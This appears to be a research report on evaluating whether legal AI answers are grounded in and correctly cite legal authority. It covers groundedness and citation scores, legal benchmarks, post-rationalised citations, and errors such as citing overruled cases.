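In most fields, a source is evidence of a fact that would be the same without it. George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, whether or not Wikipedia has the right dates. Law is different because courts treat the source as a reason to apply the rule. *Obergefell* obliges a trial judge in Ohio to recognize same-sex marriage today, even if, as some lawyers would say, the Constitution protected it long before 2015. An answer that correctly states this rule but cites *Miranda* therefore gives the wrong reason for it.

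The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a 1982 essay on commands, called this kind of reason peremptory, meaning that it is supposed to cut off deliberation. The essay, translated into Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart, 1997), starts from Thomas Hobbes's observation that a person who gives an order wants the hearer to act on it instead of weighing the arguments for and against.

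It is also content-independent. If I close a window because I am cold, my reason depends on what closing the window does. But an officer can give a dozen unrelated orders and intend each to be a reason for obeying simply because the officer gave it. Hart extends the idea beyond commands. Courts can recognise statutes, customs and, where precedent is strict, earlier judgments as reasons of the same kind, although a judgment does not command later judges.

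Schauer (2008) applies this idea to legal citation in *Authority and Authorities*. In 1916 Judge Benjamin Cardozo held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer who had not bought the product directly from it. Schauer says Cardozo ruled this way because he thought the rule was fair, efficient or otherwise desirable. Afterwards, a judge in a lower New York court had to follow *MacPherson* even if she thought the rule was a bad idea. Edmundson (2008) explains in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court* that following precedent in this sense means relying on a decision regardless of how persuasive its reasoning is.

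Judges sometimes say that they are following precedent they believe is wrong. In a 1997 abortion case quoted by Schauer, Judge Emilio Garza of the Fifth Circuit wrote that he was "forced to follow" a Supreme Court opinion he believed contrary to the Constitution. Schauer also quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the whole point of precedent is to make judges accept as true what proper analysis would show to be false. A tool that reported only the best reading of the Constitution might have matched Garza's view, but it would have misinformed a lawyer about the law Garza's court had to apply.

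Accurate prediction does not replace legal authority. Suppose a model could predict the winner of nearly every case but could give no legal basis for its forecasts. The forecasts would help a client decide whether to settle, but a judge could not use them to justify a ruling. Hart, quoted by the legal philosopher Finnis, answered theories that reduce law to prediction by saying that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

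A lawyer cannot do much with a true rule if she has no authority to cite for it. *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority*, a law review article, observes that the profession regards legal analysis without explicit supporting authority as illegitimate. The judge and the opposing lawyer need a source they can look up to confirm the rule and see whether it binds the court. The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* came to light because the opposing lawyers and the judge tried to find them. If the brief had stated the same rule without citations, they would have had no cases to look for, but the judge would have had little reason to accept the rule.

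Schauer acknowledges an objection from legal realism, whose proponents look for the causes of judicial decisions outside formal rules. Many sophisticated lawyers, he writes, regard citations as little more than decoration on decisions that judges reach for other reasons. If they are right, citing the wrong case for a true rule would do little harm. Schauer replies that if citations were only decoration, the heated disputes over whether American courts may cite foreign law and whether lawyers may cite unpublished opinions would make little sense.

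Schauer's argument shows that lawyers and judges treat authority as important, but not how often it decides a case. He considers it too daunting to work out how often courts cite optional sources for their authority rather than their reasoning. Still, whatever the realists think, a lawyer preparing a brief has to cite authorities because the judge and the other side will expect them.

Lawyers don't need authority in this strict sense for everything they say. Schauer thinks the phrase "persuasive authority" contradicts itself, because a judge who is convinced by another court's reasoning is learning from it, as she might from anyone's good argument. He prefers to call sources that a court may ignore "optional". So a lawyer needs a source for a claim about what the law is, but an argument about what the law ought to be can succeed on its merits.

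Taranukhin and Shwartz make a similar distinction for AI systems. A good-faith argument for changing the law can have legal warrant even if it would lose in court, provided that the answer describes current law accurately, labels the proposed change as an argument and discloses authority against it. Such an argument fits neither row of the true-or-false table because no court has yet accepted it, but the evaluator can still check whether the answer states its status accurately.

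### Whether a correct answer is enough for a lay user

These reasons apply mainly to people who have to persuade a court. Someone who only needs to know what to do might reasonably care about the answer alone. If the VA litigant files a notice of appeal within 60 days, the appeal is on time whether the tool cited the correct rule, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), an irrelevant case such as *Miranda*, or nothing, and the notice does not have to explain how the litigant learned the deadline.

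Many people also have no better help available. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that found low-income Americans received inadequate or no legal help for 92% of their civil legal problems. A correct answer without a source would be an improvement for many of them. Even people who can afford lawyers rarely read the cases behind the advice they get. Schauer describes similar reliance on authority outside law: he holds a golf club in a particular way only because every instruction book he has read recommends it.

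Someone who asks about a deadline cannot tell whether the answer is correct, because they don't have the evaluator's answer key. "You have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" can look equally convincing. Even a user who knew that a tool gets nine deadlines in ten right would not know whether their own was one of them. People who take a lawyer's word have some protection, because the lawyer has a professional duty to be competent and may have to pay for a mistake, but the user of a free chatbot may have nothing to rely on except the answer.

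Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that people without lawyers may treat an answer as the best guidance available, and conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to validate high-stakes legal answers. A cited source gives these people, or someone helping them, a way to check the answer. For example, a volunteer at a legal aid clinic who opens the cited rule can follow its reference to exceptions and correct a deadline the answer got wrong.

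Missing citations can also hide claims based on bad law. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled or reversed cases without citing the cases. In one answer about the powers of courts of equity, a sentence with no citation matched a Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. The researchers suspect that the tool writes its text first, adds citations afterwards and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the tool omits citations for the claims that readers most need to check.

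A source protects people only if someone opens it, though, and it can make things worse for those who don't. Magesh and colleagues write that the link to *Reynolds* served only to mislead users about how reliable the answer was. A person who did follow the link might have trusted the answer even more. They note that the reason for an error often lies outside the cited document, because a later case or statute has changed the law. Reading the source reveals a misquotation or a missed exception more readily than a rule that is no longer in force.

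For a lay user, accuracy still comes first, because an appeal can depend on getting the deadline right, whether or not the answer cites a source. Sources are still worth requiring because no tool is right every time, but only to the extent that the user or a helper can use them. A bare reference to "Fed. R. App. P. 4(a)(1)(B)" will mean little to most people.

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that tools for the public should state in plain language which facts are known, which are assumed and which the user needs to confirm locally. A tool could tell the VA litigant that the period is 60 days because the opponent is a federal agency, and link to the sentence in the rule that makes the exception. The litigant could then check the fact the deadline depends on without reading any case law.

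## Tying each claim to a passage

An answer's sources may support only some of its claims. To measure groundedness, a grader splits the answer into claims, decides which ones need authority, links each of those to a passage, and judges whether the passage supports it. Choices at any of these steps can change the score.

### Splitting the answer

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. *CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early legal benchmark (a standard set of test questions), matched citations to the sentences of an answer. But one sentence can make several claims. "The tenant must give written notice and then has 60 days to file a claim" makes two, and a statute about notice supports only the first. Later methods split such sentences into smaller units.

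Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, describe a system in which one call to a language model drafts a legal answer and a separate call checks each claim against the passage cited for it. In one example, the question is whether a contract between two companies that market products together covers ownership of the resulting intellectual property. The checker split the answer into six claims:

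- The contract governs the companies' joint marketing.
- Ending it takes 60 days' written notice.
- Either company may end it for a serious breach.
- A company may transfer its rights with consent.
- The contract does not address ownership of intellectual property.
- California law governs disputes.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. "If no federal agency is a party, you have 30 days to appeal" is correct, but if a program keeps only the second half, it becomes bad advice for the VA litigant.

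For *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a legal expert checked the claims that a program called RefChecker extracted from 152 answers. The paper reports that about 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but its own totals, 838 valid claims out of 968, give 87%. It does not explain the difference. Neither figure covers claims that RefChecker missed.

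### Deciding which claims need authority

A grader who demanded a source for every remark would spend much of the time on background. Taranukhin and Shwartz limit the check to consequential claims, those that could change what the user does, and add guidance for five kinds of statement:

- **Deadlines and filing steps** count if the answer gives a date, a form, a court or the event that starts the clock.
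- **Rights and eligibility** count if the answer says who qualifies. A generic description of a benefit does not.
- **Descriptions of authority** count if the answer calls a source binding, current or overruled. Listing a case as further reading does not.
- **Definitions** count only if the answer uses them to support advice or a conclusion.
- **Arguments and strategy** count if the answer recommends a legal theory or an objection. Saying that the point is disputed, and what to verify first, usually does not.

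The same sentence can therefore need a source in one answer and not in another. A definition of "tenant" needs a source if the answer uses it to tell a lodger that she has no right to repairs, but not if it only explains the word. Because software is unlikely to make this distinction reliably, Taranukhin and Shwartz want a legally trained person to review the list of claims, even if a model drafted it.

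### Linking and labelling

The grader then links each claim to the authority that the answer cites or implicitly relies on, or records that there is none. The link should lead to a saved copy of the source as it stood on the date of the question, because a later amendment could make a good answer look wrong.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels for the relation between a claim and its source. The examples below follow theirs, except for the subtenant example, which was invented for this report.

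| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the user's facts meet its conditions | "You have 60 days to appeal" in a case against a federal agency, citing the rule that gives 60 days in such cases |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source through a definition, exception or cross-reference | "As a subtenant, you can demand repairs", citing a statute that gives tenants this right and defines "tenant" to include subtenants |
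| Partial support | The source supports a narrower claim, or only one element of it | "Your appeal is due in 30 days" in a case against a federal agency, citing the default rule for civil cases |
| Contradiction | The source shows that the claim is false | "The undue burden test still governs abortion laws", citing *Dobbs* |
| No address | The source is on topic but does not speak to the claim | An exact appeal deadline, citing an agency's web page that only describes appeals in general |
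| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of its jurisdiction, date, court, status or the stage of the case | A California trial court's order, cited as controlling law in a British Columbia housing dispute |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the point | A confident reading of a new statute on which courts have split |

A grader can assign the first five labels largely by comparing the claim with the source and the user's facts. "Out of scope" and "unsettled" require knowledge of the surrounding law, so a grader who reads only the supplied text will usually miss them. When the source is a court judgment, even "direct support" depends on whether the supporting sentence is part of the holding.

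The labels also overlap, and the choice between them can affect the score. The 30-day rule partially supports the advice for the VA litigant, but a grader could as easily call it out of scope. Taranukhin and Shwartz count direct and inferential support, and count partial support only if the answer narrows its claim to match the source. They expect some graders to accept a source merely because it is on topic, and others to read too strictly and reject legitimate inferences.

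### Three scores for one answer

Once the claims have labels, the basic score is a fraction:

- **Groundedness** = supported claims ÷ all claims

That formula ignores where the citations point. Two further scores measure them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe citation precision as the average correctness of the citations, and citation recall as the proportion of all statements that are accurately cited:

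- **Citation precision** = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
- **Citation recall** = claims with a supporting citation ÷ all claims

Suppose a tenant with no heating asks what she can do. The search returns five sections of a fictional Housing Act, and the answer makes five claims.

| Claim | Section cited | Supported by the supplied text? | Supported by its citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
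| 1. The landlord must keep the heating working | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The tenant must give written notice of the fault | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The housing tribunal can order repairs | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The tribunal can also reduce the rent | None | Yes, by section 21 | No citation |
| 5. The tenant has 60 days from the notice to file a claim | 30 | No, section 30 gives 30 days | No |

The supplied text supports four of the five claims, so groundedness is 80%. Three of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 60%. Groundedness also depends on how finely the grader splits the answer. If claims 3 and 4 were a single claim about the tribunal's powers, groundedness would be three out of four, or 75%.

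Some legal work uses "recall" and "precision" differently. *GRACE* (2026), a study of question answering on Canadian statutes, defines section recall as the share of the statutory sections used in a reference answer that the system also cited. A system could have perfect section recall even if it attached each section to the wrong sentence.

### What the average hides

A tenant who trusts this answer and files on day 45 would miss the deadline. All three scores would be the same if the answer had given the right deadline but wrongly added that the notice must be typed, though that mistake would have taken only a few minutes of the tenant's time.

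Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest weighting each claim by the harm an error in it could do. Their weighted error is the total weight of the unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims divided by the total weight of all claims. They put deadlines in the high-risk tier but leave the weights to the test's designers, who must set them in advance. If the deadline has a weight of 10 and the other four claims 2 each, a wrong deadline gives an error of 10/18, or 56%, while the mistake about typing gives 2/18, or 11%. The unweighted error is 20% in both cases. The weights are a matter of judgment, and reducing the deadline's weight from 10 to 5 would lower the error from a wrong deadline to 38%.

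Length also distorts the average. Ten more accurate background claims would raise the answer's groundedness from 80% to 93% without helping the tenant. Deleting the deadline, which she needs to know, would raise it to 100%. To catch omissions, Taranukhin and Shwartz also measure claim recall, the share of the claims in a reference answer that the system's answer includes.

They propose a veto for the worst errors. If an answer to a high-risk question states an unsupported deadline as settled law, it gets zero for response policy, their score for whether the system handled the request appropriately. For deadlines, this is a better safeguard than any average, because correct sentences about the landlord's duties don't make up for a late filing.

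The contract answer has the same problem. The checker found full support for four of the six claims and partial support for the one about breach. It found no support for the only claim that answers the question, which is that the contract does not address ownership of intellectual property. The answer cited clause 9 for this claim, but that clause is about sharing revenue. No single clause could have supported it, because a reader has to check the whole contract to establish that something is missing.

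The system released the answer anyway, because its release check tests a draft's structure, not whether its statements are supported. The system puts the support checker's verdicts in a record attached to the answer. Qian and colleagues compared this checker with two law-trained annotators on 148 statements. It flagged 88% of the statements with inadequate support, and 80% of its warnings were right, but its finer labels agreed only weakly with the annotators'.

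### Two legal benchmarks that score claims

*CanLegalRAGBench*, by Taranukhin, Shwartz and three coauthors, has 532 questions based on real Canadian judgments. For each judgment, a language model wrote a question that an ordinary user might ask, and variations that change the user's role or a small fact. Half of the variations imitate lawyers and half laypeople. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers.

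The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family. A stronger Gemini model split each answer into claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. In the "oracle" condition, the tested model received passages only from the judgments behind the reference answer. In the "pipeline" condition, it received whatever passages the search had found.

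| Model | Groundedness, ideal documents | Groundedness, retrieved documents | Match with reference answer, ideal documents | Match with reference answer, retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 77% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma | 80% | 74% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen | 75% | 71% | 58% | 42% |

When the models worked from retrieved documents instead of ideal ones, groundedness fell by only two to five points, but agreement with the reference answer fell by 14 to 16 points. The models followed the wrong judgments almost as closely as the right ones. Textual groundedness is therefore a poor way to detect a bad search.

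The fall in agreement probably overstates the harm. Several judgments can support a good answer to the same question. When experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found relevant judgments that were missing from the reference set. A sound answer based on one of those judgments could score badly.

Not every unsupported claim was a legal error. The researchers examined 25 from Gemma's answers with ideal documents and 25 from Gemini's answers with retrieved documents. About 58% of Gemma's were hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and a confusion of "shall not" with "may not". The rest were valid background or concluding remarks. About 40% of Gemini's were hallucinations. The other 60% combined or rephrased the sources so freely that the judge did not recognise the support.

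The scoring formula may contribute to that. It counts a claim as grounded if at least one item of evidence supports it. Read literally, it gives no credit to a claim that follows only from two passages together, such as a rule and a definition. Lawyers often combine passages this way.

The team estimates from this review that between 8% and 29% of claims are hallucinations. The lower figure appears to be 40% of the roughly 20% of claims without support, and the upper figure counts all of Qwen's unsupported claims as hallucinations. The paper's abstract describes the 8–29% range as claims that the retrieved documents do not support, but by the team's own scores that share is 23–29%. Each sample had only 25 claims, so the true value of the 40% figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%. The team also largely ignored whether a judgment was still current and how much weight its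 court carried, so these scores are a poor measure of legal groundedness.

Das and colleagues tested question answering on legislation instead of case law. Their benchmark has 149 questions in English on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert reviewed them. The researchers tested eight systems, pairing each of two search methods with each of four language models.

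The retrieved text supported between 76% and 98% of the claims in the answers, depending on the system and the language. Most of these figures are higher than the Canadian ones, but the task was easier in one respect because each search covered a single known law.

In Das and colleagues' study, when GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR using keyword search, the retrieved text supported 91% of its claims, but the reference answers supported only 50%. Another 47.5% had support in a relevant passage but not in the reference answer. The study counts these as incorrect, though some may be true details that the reference answer left out, while others may misread a rule or stretch it too far. Only 1.5% of the claims had no support in either, which the study calls hallucination. The same answers could therefore be reported as having 1.5% of their claims hallucinated or only 50% supported by the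 reference answers.

The study also gives reason for caution about using software to assign the labels. RefChecker compared claims with retrieved passages and labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. The expert had found seven contradictions among the GDPR claims. RefChecker caught one of them and wrongly flagged more than 30 other claims. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24. Seven contradictions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the tenant's 60-day deadline is also a contradiction, the kind of error RefChecker mostly missed.

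### Why a working link is the weakest test

A grader can skip most of this work by checking only that each citation leads to a real document. This is roughly what LexisNexis meant by "hallucination-free" linked citations. When it released a second version of its tool in 2024, it said it was promising "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be hallucination-free in this sense. Other sellers promised more. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said for example that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues found that none of these companies had provided clear evidence for their claims.

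The tenant's answer illustrates their reply about a tool that links every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. If the answer cited *Brown* after all five claims, every link would work, so it would score 100% on the vendor's test. Its citation precision and citation recall would both be zero. Groundedness would still be 80%, because the groundedness formula only compares the claims with the supplied text. A report on a legal tool therefore needs a citation score alongside groundedness.

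Checks on whether a cited source exists can be more or less strict. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that a real document may not contain the quotation or provision cited from it.

Qian and colleagues use a somewhat stricter test than checking that a link works. In their "strict" score, an answer counts as correct only if it reaches the right conclusion, contains at least one citation, and every citation leads to a passage that the search returned for that question. Across 185 legal questions, a model with simple instructions reached the right conclusion 57% of the time, but only 38% of its answers also passed the citation test. For two systems that divided the work among several model calls, the strict score was 22%. Some answers failed only because their citations were badly formatted. The test still cannot detect when a retrieved passage does not support the claim, as with clause 9 of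 the marketing contract.

Link checks are still worth running because they take little effort and catch invented authorities. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, so at least one tool may have failed even this check.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can support a claim even if the model did not get the claim from the cited passage. The model may have recalled the rule from training and then searched the passages for a match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the cited document was supplied to the model, supports the statement, and causally affected what the model wrote.

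A cited document can support an answer even if the model did not rely on it. For example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that says so, and the reader cannot tell whether the model used it. If the model chooses citations by matching words, it could also cite a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

The researchers looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a large model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered general questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four word fragments, added it to a different passage and ran the question again. The model now cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had cited it for another point, and 12% if it was chosen at random.

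In this work, a planted phrase attracted a citation up to 57% of the time. Reports often give the result as "up to 57% of citations", but it does not measure the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They measured how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate from the result. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

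About 14% and 15% of citations moved to the altered passage on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9% on a third set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates vary too much between collections of text to be applied to judgments and statutes.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another point. If a scorer counts any citation to such a passage, the planted words appear to work 79% to 90% of the time, but the model cited these passages every time without those words. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control is zero by design, so it cannot explain the fall from 57% to one in seven on that version of the test. The two studies used different models, chose the planted words differently and counted different cases, and any of these differences could explain the fall.

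Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible reading of their result. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citation.

They also tested three models that other researchers had developed from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers to search questions. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The reward depended on the answer, so citing the wrong passage did not reduce it.

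Another approach is to look inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run to the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited. Citing depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

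When the researchers strengthened the parts of the model that promote citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the missing citations, and the correctness of its answers barely changed. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes in this model, though the researchers did not trace how it produced its answers.

None of these experiments used legal questions or a commercial legal product. They show that post-rationalisation is plausible in legal tools, but not how common it is.

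### Whether a lawyer should care

For a lawyer checking a brief, there is a good argument that it doesn't matter whether the source was found before or after the claim was written. A court wants to know whether the authority exists, applies and supports the point, not how the author found it. A lawyer who remembers a rule from law school and then looks up a case to cite for it has done nothing wrong if she reads the case. If section 30 really gave the tenant 60 days, the citation would be just as good whether the model read the section before or after writing the sentence.

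Khan and Bhuyan overstate the problem when they argue that post-rationalisation defeats even a careful reader, who opens the cited passage, finds the words of the claim and is reassured. The altered plot summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", but it does not say that he was in *The Dark Knight*. A reader who checked whether the passage supported the claim, rather than whether it contained similar words, would reject the claim.

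The argument is weaker for a lawyer who checks only some of the citations. If a tool writes from its sources, a few good citations are some evidence that the others are good too. If it writes from memory and then looks for matching text, the citations are likely to be good where the model's memory is right, so checking citations on familiar points gives little evidence about those on obscure ones. A search for text that matches a finished sentence is also unlikely to turn up the exception or later case that would have changed the sentence.

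Whether a tool answers from its retrieved sources or from its training data matters most to someone buying or building it. A legal database subscription is worth paying for partly because the publisher updates the database when the law changes. A model that relies on its training data may still give the old rule after the update and cite the amended section for it. Checking each answer against the section it cites would expose the error, but only after the tool had made it.

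Wallat and colleagues suggest that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, a faithful model should change its statement or rely on something else. A firm considering a tool could test this by changing 30 days to 45 in a test copy of a statute and asking the question again. If the tool still answered 30 and cited the altered section, the firm would know that the citation did not show where the answer came from.

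## Reading the source as law

A model can copy a sentence from the passage it cites and still misstate the law, because much of a judgment's text is not what the court decided. The Thomson Reuters definition of groundedness includes faithful legal interpretation as a separate requirement. To apply it, a grader has to determine whose view a passage states, whether the court agreed, and whether the ruling still stands.

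Software usually compares a claim with a passage in one of two ways. Word matching measures how much wording they share. An entailment test uses a model to judge whether the claim must be true if the passage is true. Magesh and colleagues found errors in the commercial tools of spring 2024 that one or both of these checks could miss.

### Who is speaking, and whether the court agreed

*Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who had obtained mortgages by fraud and had to repay the banks' losses. The statute reduces the amount owed by the value of any part of the lost property that the victim gets back. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral, here the houses, has received part of the loan money back. The Supreme Court had held the opposite, reading "any part of the property" as the money the banks had lost, not the collateral.

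The answer and the holding use almost the same words, so word matching would pass the answer. An entailment test should find a contradiction if given the holding, but it could easily pass the answer if given only a paragraph setting out Robers's own argument.

This mistake is easy to make with appeal judgments, because a court has to describe a ruling before it can reverse it. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, an Alaska trial court had ruled on policy grounds that a patient without a physical injury could not recover damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. Westlaw's tool attributed that view to the Supreme Court of Alaska, which had reversed the ruling and let the question go to a jury. An extract that ended before the reversal would contain nearly everything in the tool's sentence.

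Westlaw's tool attributed a party's position to the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a case that arose from the online game Second Life. The court wrote that Linden, the company behind the game, "announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". The tool wrote that the court recognised this protection. Word matching would give the tool's sentence a high score because little except the subject had changed. A good entailment test would catch the change if the passage included the words "Linden announced". But an opinion may name a speaker once and then summarise the argument for several paragraphs, and an extract from the middle would leave the name out.

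Magesh and colleagues classed the *Bragg* answer as a reasoning error because the passage the tool cited shows who is speaking. They found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. For Lexis+ AI, poor search results (47%) and inapplicable authority (38%) were more common causes, though one answer could have several. Checking answers more strictly against the retrieved text might therefore have removed many of Westlaw's errors, but it would have helped Lexis+ AI less.

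### Whether the ruling still stands

American federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in three-judge panels. The full court, or a larger group of its judges, can rehear a case "en banc" and replace the panel's ruling. That happened in *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington*, a dispute about the interest on pooled accounts in which lawyers hold clients' money. A Ninth Circuit panel held that using this interest for charity was automatically a "taking" of the clients' property under the Fifth Amendment. The en banc court overruled the panel and applied a test that depends on the circumstances. Westlaw's tool stated the panel's holding correctly but, as Magesh and colleagues read the answer, attributed it to the en banc court.

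A checker with only the panel's opinion would find complete support for the answer. Both opinions have the same case name and come from the same court, so those details would not distinguish them. The checker needs the later opinion, or at least a record that it exists.

In other cases, the problem can be found in the cited document. Lexis+ AI answered that when a driver cannot produce identification, police may reasonably search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described a California case, *Arturo D.*, that had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A court that overturns a precedent normally explains first what the precedent allowed, so *Lopez* is likely to contain a clear statement of the old rule. An entailment test could pass the answer when given only that extract and fail it when given the full opinion.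 Even then, the description of *Arturo D.* would pass, because the court did uphold the search, but the answer wrongly presents the rule as current.

Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake with a statute. It described a Missouri law that made sleeping or camping on state-owned land without permission a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State* (2023), but did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. The description came from the court's statement of the facts and its analysis, so both kinds of test could pass it. A checker looking for contradictions may find none, because the fault is an omission. A checker would be much more likely to catch the omission if it always received the part of the judgment that states the outcome along with the passage. This would also help with *Chizmar*.

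The error in the undue burden answer described earlier is harder to catch, because the case it cited, *Reynolds*, was decided before *Dobbs* and so could not mention it.

### Court, place, date and stage of the case

Some errors can be recognized just by knowing the hierarchy of the courts. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a Nebraska Supreme Court decision had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court has that power, so a lawyer can reject the claim without opening either case. The Nebraska decision had not cited *Millbrook* at all. Software could also reject the claim if the database recorded which court issued each decision and that court's rank.

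A court's rank also matters, even when each source roughly supports what the answer attributes to it. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove about causation in a retaliation claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, which Magesh and colleagues identify as the most recent controlling case, and two older trial-court rulings that took a different approach. Every sentence in the answer might pass a test that compared it only with its own citation. The mistake was to treat the lower-court rulings as leaving open a question that the higher court had answered.

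The stage of a case can change the rule too. In *Vadatech v. Overnight*, a Nevada trial court recited the standard trial courts use to award attorney's fees. Lexis+ AI presented it as the standard for appeals courts reviewing such awards, and wrongly stated that those courts could change an award without finding an abuse of discretion. The two standards share much of their vocabulary, so a checker has to notice which court is applying which.

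Taranukhin and Shwartz sort errors like these into eight failure modes. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third gives what a checker would need to detect each mode.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The case, statute, quotation or docket does not exist | A database of real documents |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | The passage, with enough context to show who is speaking and whether the court agreed |
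| Authority status | The answer presents dicta, a dissent, a trial ruling or a commentary as controlling law | The whole document and the rank of the court |
| Jurisdiction | The answer uses law from the wrong place, agency or court system | The user's location and the territory the source covers |
| Temporality | A court or legislature has changed or suspended the rule, or it is not yet in force | Later cases and statutes, and their dates |
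| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof, the standard of review or the remedy sought | The user's situation and the stage at which the source applies |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a legal mistake in the question | The correct law, found independently of the question |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority is missing or divided, or key facts are unknown | A wider search of the law and a list of the missing facts |

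Attribution is the only one of the eight that a checker can often settle from the passage alone, and even then much depends on where the passage ends, as *Chizmar* shows. For the other seven, the checker needs facts from outside the passage, some of them from the user. For example, the VA litigant's appeal deadline depended on who the other party was.

Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that existing scores will miss problems with attribution, authority status and procedural posture most often, and problems with existence least often. This prediction still needs to be tested on real tools. They suggest auditing it by keeping a relevant source in view, changing the jurisdiction, date or court in the question, and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. They also object to treating legal support as ordinary entailment, because judging what a rule implies requires specialised legal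 knowledge once definitions, exceptions and burdens of proof are involved.

### How citators track later treatment

Editors at legal publishers build a citator by reading new judgments and recording how each one treats the earlier cases it discusses. A later court may overrule a case, criticise its reasoning, or distinguish it by explaining why it does not apply to the new facts. Shepard's and KeyCite turn these records into coloured symbols beside the case.

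A citator symbol summarises a whole case, but a citation usually relies on one point in it. On Westlaw, a red KeyCite flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, though a lawyer can still cite it for points that remain good law. The absence of a flag does not guarantee that a case is good law, as the favourable symbol beside *Reynolds* showed. A grader therefore has to identify the point the later court rejected and compare it with the claim.

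A tool can also use a citator too late. Westlaw's tool may have added citations only after writing its answer, leaving out flagged cases at that stage. The evidence for this is indirect, because Magesh and colleagues could see only the answers and the list of search results. In their labeled sample, the tool discussed red-flagged cases but never cited one.

If the inference is correct, the citator worked but the tool consulted it too late. If the tool had checked the flags before writing, it could have removed the overruled passage or warned the model about it. Checking afterwards removed only the citation and left the bad claim in the answer. This can raise a tool's citation precision, because the bad citation is no longer counted, but the uncited claim still lowers its citation recall.

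Citators also make mistakes. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) cite studies from 2000 and 2018 that found the main commercial services missed or mislabeled a substantial portion of negative treatments. They then tested whether language models could label treatments as the editors do, using corrected labels from the 2018 study. They began with 329 pairs, each matching an earlier case with a later one that discussed it, but found the later opinion for only 239 on CourtListener, a free archive of American judgments.

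The models read the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case and chose a label. With five broad labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, choosing an acceptable one for 79% of the pairs. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that label was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs. Gemini identified 21 of the 30 pairs in which the later court had overruled or reversed the earlier case, or recognised that another court had done so. With 16 finer labels, GPT-5-mini did best, scoring 68%.

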